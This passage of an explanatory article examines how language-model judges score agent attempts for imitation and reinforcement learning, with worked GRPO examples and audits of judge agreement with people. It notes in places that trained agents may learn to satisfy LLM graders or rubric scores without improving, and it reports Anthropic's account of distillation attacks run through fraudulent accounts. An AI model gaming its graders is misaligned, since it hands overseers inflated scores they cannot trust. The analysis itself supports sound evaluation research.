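The Judge's wording of a check strongly affects how well the Probe can carry it out. One task was to disable a setting called Presenter Console in a slide program. The Probe took nine steps and never found the setting when the check stated only this condition, but took two steps when the check also named the menu. The Judge also needs to stop checking once it has enough evidence for a verdict. If every slide must have notes, one slide without notes shows that the requirement isn't met, but GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and reached no verdict.

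Wang and colleagues therefore trained small models for the Judge's role. The Judge first imitated about 1,270 verifications by Kimi-K2.6 that had reached the correct verdict, and then learned by reinforcement learning, with executable tests supplying the right answers. The rewards were:

| Final verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
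| Still uncertain, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when the Judge should probe. If the Judge is correct with probability *p* on the recording alone, an immediate verdict earns 1.7*p* − 0.7 on average. If probing always led to the correct verdict, it would earn 0.7. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.82, so the Judge should answer immediately if its confidence is higher than that. Probing sometimes misleads the Judge or settles nothing, so the real threshold is lower.

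On desktop tasks, the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge matched the executable tests in 74.1% of cases without the Probe and in 82.0% when it could use the Probe twice. On web tasks, training raised agreement only from 61.5% to 62.75%. Wang and colleagues also used the verdicts to reward a 4-billion-parameter student in reinforcement learning. The student solved 47.1% of 280 desktop tasks at least once in four tries, compared with 43.9% before this training. When an untrained Judge with the same Probe supplied the reward, the student solved 45.7%, or four fewer tasks. The trained Judge called for the Probe in only 4.3% of the student's attempts, so nearly all the rewards were still based on recordings alone.

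Probing requires the sandbox to stay open after the attempt ends, which is easy on a cloned site but risky on a live one.

### Scores between the whole numbers

Many judges give whole-number scores, so a good attempt and a slightly flawed one often get the same score. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares attempts by their scores.

Before writing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and an ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 90% probability of a 5 and a 10% probability of a 4, and gives another attempt 60% and 40%. Both attempts receive a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.9 and 4.6. It uses a 20-step scale, with a letter for each step, and averages the result over repeated runs and several criteria.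 For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

They tested this on two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up a database query, one correct and one subtly wrong. An ordinary judge using a 1–5 scale scored the pair 100 times, giving them the same score 88 times and the correct one a higher score 12 times. Weighted averages on the 20-step scale produced no ties. The correct attempt scored higher 77 times, but the wrong one scored higher 23 times, which never happened with the ordinary judge.

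Over many pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied 26.7% of pairs when scores were whole numbers and none when they were weighted averages. A single weighted score was about as accurate as the average of 16 whole-number scores. Combining three separate criteria also helped, ranking 78.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion.

Kwok and colleagues mainly use the scores to pick the best of several finished attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks on a single attempt. Using the judge to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. They also used the scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning for maths problems and a robot task, but not yet for agents that work through many turns.

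The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write out its analysis and passed the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the scoring. The two models together ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### Repeated judging

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same trajectory, so developers often run it several times. The Universal Verifier can take the median of several process scores and the majority of several outcome verdicts. The median limits the effect of one odd run. If three runs give 0.3, 0.85 and 0.9, the median of 0.85 passes, while the average of 0.68 would fail.

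Voting works well against random errors. If a judge errs independently in 20% of runs, the majority of three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. But voting makes an error more likely when most runs are expected to make it. Suppose the confirmation page looks perfect and the old booking is out of sight, so that each run has an 80% chance of accepting the failed attempt. The majority of three will then accept it 89.6% of the time. Kwok and colleagues make the same point statistically, noting that averaging more runs reduces the variance of a score but not its bias.

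The Universal Verifier repeats only the rescoring, the search for side effects and the outcome decision, so every vote uses the same rubric and the same selected screenshots. An error in either, such as an invented requirement in the rubric, therefore affects every vote. Repeating these steps also doesn't reduce the variation introduced when the rubric is written, which Rosset and colleagues blame for much of the judge's overall variation. With identical prompts, the judge's agreement with people ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. Writing several rubrics and scoring against each would address this but cost more.

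Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how much independent information the panel held, he used a standard formula:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but to only one when they always err together (*r* = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

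The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority answer from 100 people as correct, and people often disagree on these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But his adjustment for difficulty explains only a small part of the gap between the panel and the simulation. To rely on the best single judge instead, a developer would need human labels to identify it.

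*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges comparing pairs of answers gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On one data set, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, so mixing families may still help somewhat.

Neither study used agent trajectories, where the correlation between judges could be higher or lower. It is likely to be high when every judge reads the same incomplete recording. In the hotel booking example, one judge that opens the list of reservations would probably be more useful than nine that read the confirmation page.

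## How the judge's scores train the student

The judge's verdict on a demonstration usually only determines whether the student is trained to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, a score's effect also depends on how the judge scored other attempts at the same task.

### The two stages in Orchard

Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, but only the web agent used a judge in both stages. GPT-4.1 filtered the demonstrations from the teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, and later supplied the reward for the student, Qwen3-VL-4B. The software repair agent got its basic reward from hidden tests, and the office assistant got its reward from test scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written along with the tasks.

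The web teacher attempted 15,601 tasks four times each, and GPT-4.1 accepted about half of the attempts. Peng and colleagues used only 412 of the roughly 31,000 accepted demonstrations. They chose the task source that covered more of the popular websites, kept the shortest accepted attempt at each task, and took at most 20 tasks from any one site. They kept the set small because they think a student that copies too much settles into a narrow routine that reinforcement learning can't easily change.

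Results from their software agent offer some support for this view. After reinforcement learning, a student that had first imitated 512 demonstrations scored 6.7 points higher on repairs in other programming languages, while one that had imitated 107,000 scored slightly lower. On the standard repair benchmark, however, the student with 107,000 demonstrations gained more (3.2 points against 2.0) and finished far ahead.

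In the second stage, the web student practised on 2,198 tasks, including 687 that the teacher had failed in all four attempts. An attempt scored 1 if GPT-4.1 accepted it and every reply had a valid format, −1 if repeated malformed replies ended it, and 0 otherwise. The training program ignored attempts that ended at a CAPTCHA or whose call to the judge failed. Peng and colleagues first limited attempts to 15 steps, which takes less compute, and raised the limit to 30 once the student stopped improving.

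These are the success rates in per cent. DeepShop is a benchmark of online shopping tasks.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 49.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Student after imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Teacher | 63.1 | 63.7 | 56.7 |

Language models also graded these benchmarks, so part of the second gain may be skill at satisfying such graders. A student that skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning earned similar rewards in training but stayed below 40% on the tasks used to monitor progress, while the student that had imitated first passed 50%. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a student is getting better at new tasks.

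### How GRPO uses a group of scores

GRPO converts each score in a group of attempts at the same task into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The training program applies an attempt's advantage to every word fragment the student wrote in that attempt, both reasoning and actions. A positive advantage makes those fragments more probable, and a negative advantage makes them less probable. Training therefore reinforces a wasted click in a successful attempt as much as the click that saved the new dates.

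Suppose the student tries the hotel booking change eight times, the group size that Peng and colleagues used for software repairs and office tasks. The judge accepts three attempts, which score 1, and rejects five, which score 0. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected attempt gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77.

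Suppose one of the three accepted attempts changed the arrival date but not the departure date. A correct grader would have accepted only two, for an average score of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Attempts | Advantage from this judge | Advantage from correct grading |
|---|---|---|
| Two real successes | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| One failure accepted by mistake | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five failures correctly rejected | −0.77 | −0.58 |

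The error most affects the failed attempt that the judge accepted, which the student learns to repeat instead of avoid. It also affects the other seven attempts. The real successes get only three quarters of the encouragement they should, and the five recognised failures get a third more discouragement than they should. A false negative has the reverse effect. If three attempts succeed and the judge rejects one of them, that attempt gets −0.58 instead of +1.29.

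An accepted attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group are accepted. If all eight attempts fail and the judge accepts one by mistake, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, about twice that of an accepted attempt in the example above. Correct grading would have given all eight the same score, and so no training signal. Within a single group, a false positive therefore does the most damage on a task that the student can't yet do.

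*Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, uses a version of this method without dividing by the standard deviation. The lone false positive gets +0.875, compared with +0.625 for each acceptance in a group with three, so its extra weight is smaller than it would be with the division.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When all eight attempts in a group get the same score, the student learns nothing from them, though the developer has still paid for them. For the web agent, Peng and colleagues dropped such groups. For software repairs, they first had the student try each candidate task eight times and kept only the tasks it solved one to four times. During training, the student made 16 attempts at each task, and the program picked eight of them, aiming for three to five successes. If 4 of the 16 succeed, for example, the chosen group contains all four, and each success gets an advantage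 of +1.00. In an ordinary group with two successes in eight, each success would get +1.73.

Hidden tests decided which repairs had succeeded. If a fallible judge decided instead, searching more attempts for successes would also turn up more false ones. A judge that accepts 5% of failed attempts has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of eight failures, and a 56% chance of accepting at least one of sixteen.

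### Partial credit

Another way to avoid identical scores is to reward partial progress. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to work with tools such as databases, calendars and email clients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each item of a task's rubric as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential items passed, so an attempt that passed three of five scored 0.6. They report no imitation stage before the reinforcement learning.

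After training on 3,000 tasks, the model's coverage of rubric items on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The team works at Scale Labs, and Scale built the training data, so the result also serves as advertising for the data. The result is little evidence about the effect of partial credit, because the team reports no comparison run with a pass-or-fail reward.

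They argue for partial credit on the grounds that more than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task, so with a pass-or-fail reward most training batches would have contained no signal. But if every attempt had a 15% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group would fail only 27% of the time. The real figure would be higher, and may well exceed half, because failures cluster on the hardest tasks. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty, as Peng and colleagues did, would reduce that figure.

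Partial credit has its own drawback, because GRPO rewards the best attempt in a group even when every attempt failed. Suppose one attempt scores 0.6, two score 0.4 and five score 0.2. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the best attempt gets an advantage of +2.12, more than a real success got in the booking example. This is useful if the attempt made real progress, but if the judge misread one or two rubric items, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the mistake.

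Even when an attempt deserves credit, some of that credit can go to the wrong actions. In one task, the agent had to find out when the author of a support comment last logged in and calculate a customer feedback rate. It found the login date, but for the feedback rate it searched a financial database and downloaded share prices. If this attempt scores higher than the rest of its group, GRPO reinforces the share price search as much as the login search.

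### Scoring how the work was done

For their software agent, Peng and colleagues also tried a reward for good working habits. A judge reads the whole trajectory and scores it on seven criteria. Six of them concern how well the agent tested its own work and carry 85% of the weight, while the seventh concerns the repair. The agent loses points if it ignores a failed test or writes a check that could never fail. The judge can see the official tests and the human developers' repair, but may use them only to assess whether the agent's own tests were relevant and thorough enough.

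The starting model solved 61.4% of the SWE-bench Verified repairs. Reinforcement learning with hidden tests and balanced groups raised this to 69.1%, and the run with the judge's rubric reached 69.7%. The difference between the two runs is three repairs out of 500, too small to show that the rubric helped the agent solve more. The rubric scores also rose to 0.76 during training, but the training directly rewarded those scores. The agent may have learned to test its work more carefully, or only to produce what the judge scores highly.

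A teacher can also score the student's work without writing a verdict. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each word fragment the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With a 397-billion-parameter teacher from the same model family, this alone raised the software agent's score from 61.4% to 66.1%. Adding the hidden tests as a second source of reward raised it to 69.3%, about the same as using the tests with balanced groups. This method gives feedback on every fragment, but it moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes.

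### Scoring each step

Step scores are meant to separate the useful actions in a trajectory from the useless ones. Peng and colleagues used them in the imitation stage to keep the useful parts of failed demonstrations. The teacher that had made the attempt, either MiniMax-M2.5 or Qwen3.5-397B, reread it with the test results and estimated the chance of success at selected steps. They trained the student only on the stretches where this estimate was rising, typically while the teacher was exploring the code and locating the fault.

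Adding about 32,500 of these partial demonstrations to 32,000 successful ones raised the student's success rate from 59.3% to 61.2%. It also doubled the number of trajectories, which may explain some of the gain. The prompt told the model to start its estimate at 0.3 to 0.5, raise it during correct exploration and lower it at the critical mistake. Peng and colleagues cite the fact that the estimates rise and then fall in 98.9% of attempts as evidence of accuracy, but this mostly shows that the model followed instructions.

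*Echoverse* combines step scores with an outcome score in reinforcement learning. Its agents practise in synthetic applications whose databases the developers control. At the end of an attempt, a program lists what has changed in the database, and a language model compares the list with the change the task required. If the task is a question, the model compares the agent's answer with one taken from the database, and would accept $288 for $287.62. The model isn't given the screenshots or the agent's account of its work, so a confident closing message can't affect the score. It allows unrequested changes, such as starring an email while marking it as read, so an agent that made the right hotel booking and an extra one might pass.

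A second judge scores each step, and the reward combines both judges' scores. Pandya and colleagues trained an agent in five of these applications, using only tasks it had solved one to three times in four trial attempts. Its score on held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. That gain came from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

*Echoverse* suggests that a reward is only as good as the application the agent trains in. Generated applications, tasks and graders all start out with defects, so Pandya and colleagues check each graded attempt for defects to fix before they blame the agent for a failure. A model trained on the repaired version of one application had a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 16.2% when trained on the unrepaired version.

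### Does a good judge have to be good at the task?

Developers often choose the strongest model they can afford as the judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that performs a task badly can still provide useful step scores. The paper uses "teacher" to mean a model that scores a student's steps during training but does not provide demonstrations.

JEV is a model that chooses among given options or answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, JEV completed 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained by GRPO on outcomes alone completed 72.8%. When JEV also scored each of the student's actions, and the training program added those scores to the GRPO advantages, the student completed 82.9%. In WebShop, a simulated shop, adding JEV's scores raised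 the success rate from 56.8% to 71.4%.

JEV's failures as an actor help to explain this. When asked to put a heated mug on a table, it tended to put the mug down cold. Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments when the object was already at its destination but still needed heating, cooling or cleaning. JEV gave the necessary step a probability of only 14.6%. The probability rose to 77.6% when they removed the placing part of the goal, so JEV could identify the step, but the easier goal of placing the object made it less likely to choose it. A judge that reads the finished attempt doesn't have to predict the result of putting the mug down cold, because the result is already in the attempt.

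The wording of the question mattered as much as the evidence. When JEV was given the whole attempt and asked after each action whether the task would succeed, it scored every action nearly the same, because all the actions in an attempt share one outcome. Actions that achieved part of the goal averaged 0.63, and actions that changed nothing averaged 0.58. When JEV was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. In ALFWorld, a student trained on scores from the first question completed 69.3% of tasks, fewer than a student trained without step scores.

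So weakness at a task doesn't disqualify a model from scoring it. A model can also score badly on tasks it can do, as GPT-4 did with maths problems. But Liu and colleagues don't show that ability is irrelevant, because JEV was the only judge they used to train a student. They also tested five other models at acting and judging, and step scores from one that completed 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks might have trained an even better student. Testing candidate judges on recorded attempts with known results is a better way to choose one than comparing their benchmark scores as agents, which were also a poor guide for choosing a demonstrator in the *OpenThoughts-Agent* experiments.

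### Judges rented from another developer

The judge and the student often come from different companies. Dumitru and colleagues, for instance, used an Anthropic model to reward a Qwen model. This is technically simple, but AI companies restrict how competitors may use their models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. It said Claude graded answers against rubrics in some of these, which made it a reward model for reinforcement learning. It said others were used to collect reasoning or to produce replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy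 censors. Anthropic gave no separate figure for grading. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and reports from industry partners, but it did not publish the underlying records.

In his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert called 150,000 samples a very small amount for training a language model and predicted they would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He suspected that a small team was experimenting with rubrics. He also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had supplied live rewards during a training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts.

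If all 150,000 exchanges were verdicts, they would cover about three and a half typical *OpenWebRL* runs. With a judge as elaborate as the Universal Verifier, they would cover only about 2,300 attempts. Either amount is enough for a research experiment, which fits Lambert's reading, but small for training a leading model.

Lambert also points out that reinforcement learning limits what a developer can take from a rival, because the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing. The developer can still get grades from the rival's model. Claude's grades could be valuable even if Claude never graded attempts while the student was training, since a developer can train its own judge on saved grades, as *OpenWebRL* did with GPT-4.1's. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether DeepSeek did this.

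## How often judges agree with people

A developer can audit a judge by having people grade some of the same trajectories and comparing their grades with the judge's. The audit treats the human grades as correct, so mistakes in them make it less reliable. The result also depends on which trajectories people grade and how the developer summarises the comparison.

### How an audit works

The developer's own staff, outside contractors or specialists in the task can label trajectories. In-house staff know the grading rules best, but they may share the assumptions of the people who designed the judge. Some work needs specialist graders. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two practising investment bankers graded each spreadsheet and presentation, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

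Labellers should give their verdicts before they see the judge's, because the judge's reasoning could sway them. Having two people label each trajectory independently also shows how much people agree on what counts as success.

From a random sample of all attempts, the developer can estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. A sample of accepted attempts gives only the purity, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, because it contains none of the attempts the judge rejected. Some audits take equal numbers of accepted and rejected attempts, then weight the results by how often the judge accepts.

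Raw agreement can mislead when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and a person accepts 10. A judge that rejects everything agrees with the person on 90 attempts without recognising a single success. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking account of chance agreement, which is how often the two would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random:

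kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a person accepts 10 of 100 attempts, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the person on 90% of them. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Another judge accepts 10 attempts, including 5 that the person accepted. It also agrees with the person 90% of the time, because both accept 5 attempts and both reject 85. By chance, both would accept 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would reject 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If the person and the judge each accepted half of the attempts, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every attempt.

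Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, so an audit should report the error rates as well.

### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues released their audit as a benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 trajectories by Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks. Annotators managed by Browserbase practised on ten trajectories with known answers, then labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, with at least two annotators for each attempt. These are the results for outcome, including false-positive rates (FPR) and false-negative rates (FNR).

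| Judge and model | FPR, 140 set | FNR, 140 set | Kappa, 140 set | FPR, 106 set | FNR, 106 set | Kappa, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
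| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Switching the two older judges to GPT-5.2 reduced their false positives and increased their false negatives on both sets. On the 140 trajectories, WebJudge rejected so many successful ones that its overall accuracy fell from 72% to 64%.

Other experiments by Rosset and colleagues suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage depends on both its design and its model, although the researchers conclude that it comes from the design alone. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a false-positive rate of 0.36 and a false-negative rate of 0.12 on the 140 trajectories, both lower than the WebVoyager judge's rates with the same model. Both rates were also lower than WebJudge's when the two judges ran on o4-mini. So the design helps, but the false-positive rate came close to zero only with GPT-5.2, and it was 0.07 with the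 newer GPT-5.4.

The rate of 0.01 comes from a small sample. The published figures imply that about 81 of the 140 attempts succeeded and 59 failed. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of failures would still reject all 59 about one time in 20. The judge's designer had also refined it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with human labels on this set, so the 106 trajectories are a fairer test of how the judge handles new cases.

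Only about 17 attempts on that set succeeded, so even with a false-positive rate of 0.08, a large share of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. It accepted about 12 of the successes and about 7 of the failures, for a purity (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) of roughly 62%. On the 140 trajectories, its purity was about 99%.

Agreement was lower for process, the score that the Fara-1.5 filter uses on live sites. The Universal Verifier's false-positive rates were 0.04 and 0.20, its false-negative rates were 0.24 and 0.29, and its kappas were 0.59 and 0.43. People also agree less about process. Before seeing the judge's verdicts, pairs of Browserbase annotators had a kappa of 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process, depending on how they recorded it. The judge's rubric scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.61, almost the same as the 0.62 between annotators.

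### What happened when people saw the judge's reasoning

The Browserbase annotators graded each trajectory twice. In the first round, they saw the task, the trajectory and the judge's rubric without its scores. In the second, they saw the judge's scores and verdict, and could agree or disagree. The table's results for the 106 trajectories use the second-round labels. Against the first-round labels, the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.05, a false-negative rate of 0.62 and a kappa of 0.39.

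Between the two rounds, annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, about one in six, and 33 of those changes were towards the judge's verdict. In 31 cases, they changed a success to a failure. The published rates imply that people counted about 30 successes among the 106 attempts in the first round and about 17 in the second.

Some of these changes corrected human mistakes. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at several UPS pick-up points because they sounded like services UPS normally offers. After reading the judge's reasoning and rechecking the screenshots, the annotator found that no screenshot showed those services. In another attempt, the agent had filtered one platform for weekly house cleaning but recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no evidence that this cleaner came weekly. The Porsche search was similar. Anyone can check mistakes like these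 against the screenshots, whether the judge or a person points them out.

Annotators may have made other changes out of deference, since an unsure annotator could easily give way to a detailed argument. Both explanations predict changes from success to failure, because the judge was stricter than the annotators and most disagreements were about attempts that only the people had accepted. A better test would show some annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasoning and ask others to look again without any verdict, since a second look can change a label by itself. Rosset and colleagues report neither. The annotators didn't always defer, though, and still accepted about 6 of the attempts that the judge had rejected.

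The choice of labels affects the paper's main claim, that the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. With the second-round labels, the judge's kappa for outcome is 0.58, slightly above the annotators' kappa with each other. With the first-round labels, the judge's kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Raw agreement on the first-round labels is about 80% in both cases, so the claim does hold for raw agreement. The second-round labels may also put the older judges at a disadvantage, because people revised those labels after reading the Universal Verifier's arguments.

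The low false-positive rate doesn't depend much on which labels one uses, but the false-negative rate may be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6.

### Two audits of desktop agents

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports much closer agreement. Kimi K2.5 demonstrated tasks in 16 desktop applications, using the mouse and typed commands. GPT-5.4 judged the attempts, and a 9-billion-parameter student, Qwen3.5-9B, learned only by imitating the accepted ones. For each application, three annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores graded 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts as full successes, partial successes or failures.

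Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes, which gives a purity of 99.0%. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 25 were full successes. Shi and colleagues call this 5.2% of rejected attempts a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of good attempts that the judge rejected. The judge accepted about 53% of all attempts, so the false-negative rate is about 4.5% and the false-positive rate is about 1.2%. Shi and colleagues report 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 after weighting by the acceptance rate.

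These figures count partial successes as failures. Another 406 of the rejected attempts were partial successes, and if those counted as successes, the false-negative rate would be about 44%. The strict definition suits a filter meant to keep only finished work, but a developer who wanted to reward partial progress would find very different results in this audit.

The judge also had better evidence than a judge of web tasks usually has. It could check command output and the contents of exported files, while a judge watching an agent on a live shopping site has nothing comparable. Its instructions were to trust this evidence over a screenshot that might be out of date.

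*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out desktop tasks and Qwen3-VL-32B to judge the results, again for imitation only. Annotators who couldn't see the verdicts agreed with the judge on 87 of 100 trajectories (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). Wei and colleagues drew the sample after filtering, apparently from accepted attempts only, so the 87% is the share of the training data that people also judged successful. It doesn't measure how many failures the judge caught or how many successes it rejected. Kappa would be 0 whatever that share was, because the judge gave every attempt in the sample the same verdict.

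The pipeline also made success easier by adjusting the task to fit the attempt. If the agent chose font size 19 when the task specified 20, a model could rewrite the task to specify 19. The annotators then graded the attempt against the final description rather than the original.

The judges shouldn't be ranked by these figures, because both kappa and the purity of what a judge accepts depend on how many attempts succeeded. With its error rates from the 106 trajectories, the Universal Verifier would reach a purity of about 90% instead of 62% if half of the attempts had succeeded. Between the Browserbase annotators' two rounds of grading, their agreement with each other on outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because successes had become rarer, which raised chance agreement. A fair comparison requires running the judges on the same trajectories and scoring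 them against the same labels.

### Judging single steps

Some reinforcement learning methods reward individual steps, and checking a judge's final verdicts doesn't show whether its step scores are accurate. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent has to complete in order. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal it addressed, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same trajectory independently before the two compared their labels.

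The two annotators agreed closely, with kappas from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the subgoal a step addressed. These values are well above the 0.57 for outcome in CUAVerifierBench, perhaps because the questions were narrower and the annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

Wang and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "no", so a judge can't do well by ignoring the rarer answer. These are the scores out of 100 for the human reviewers and for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting.

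| Question about a step | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it address? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge can tell when a subgoal is complete almost as well as a person can, but it is much worse at telling whether a step helped. Some steps could reasonably be judged either way, such as an edit that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. The judge also calls subgoals infeasible less often than people do, in 5.1% of cases compared with 15.3%.

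More reasoning doesn't fix this. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for completion from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its score for feasibility from 67.5 to 61.9. A developer might do better to reward completed subgoals than to ask the judge whether each step helped. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested only the judges and didn't train a student on their scores.

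### Judging single criteria

Dücker and colleagues checked verdicts on individual rubric criteria, using 2,464 criteria from 24 investment banking tasks. Two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right about two thirds of the time without finding any unmet criteria. Dücker and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for unmet criteria, which would be zero for that judge.

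The study's own judge, Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on 9.2% of criteria, or about ten verdicts in a typical task with 104 criteria. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about whether a figure matched its source, but on 16.1% of those about visual presentation and 15.4% of those that required tracing a value between parts of the work. All four judges in the study were wrong on at least 14% of the value-tracing criteria. An agent trained on such verdicts could get much more reliable feedback on its figures than on its layout.

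A judge's accuracy in one environment may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Archipelago, a judge that reads text extracted from the agent's files, was wrong on 10.3% of the criteria for banking tasks and 21.8% of those for personal tasks, such as sending messages and managing a calendar. AutoRubric, which reads only the record of the agent's actions, was wrong on 11.1% for banking and 7.6% for personal tasks. A developer who chose between the two using the banking results would have picked the worse judge for the personal tasks. Dücker and colleagues used one attempt per task and did not test whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent.

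### When two judges agree

The human labels for *OSWorld-Pro* took more than 5,000 hours of work. It takes less human work to check a judge by having another model grade the same trajectories, as in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026). That project trains agents to give each subagent only the tools and files it needs. Its judge, GLM-5.2, kept 2,871 of 4,413 demonstrations for imitation. GPT-6 Sol then graded a random 100 of the unfiltered demonstrations and agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91.

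*From Procedures to Permissions* accurately describes this comparison as a measure of how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge. It also takes the result as support for using a model as the filter, but the comparison provides little support for that because no person graded the sample.

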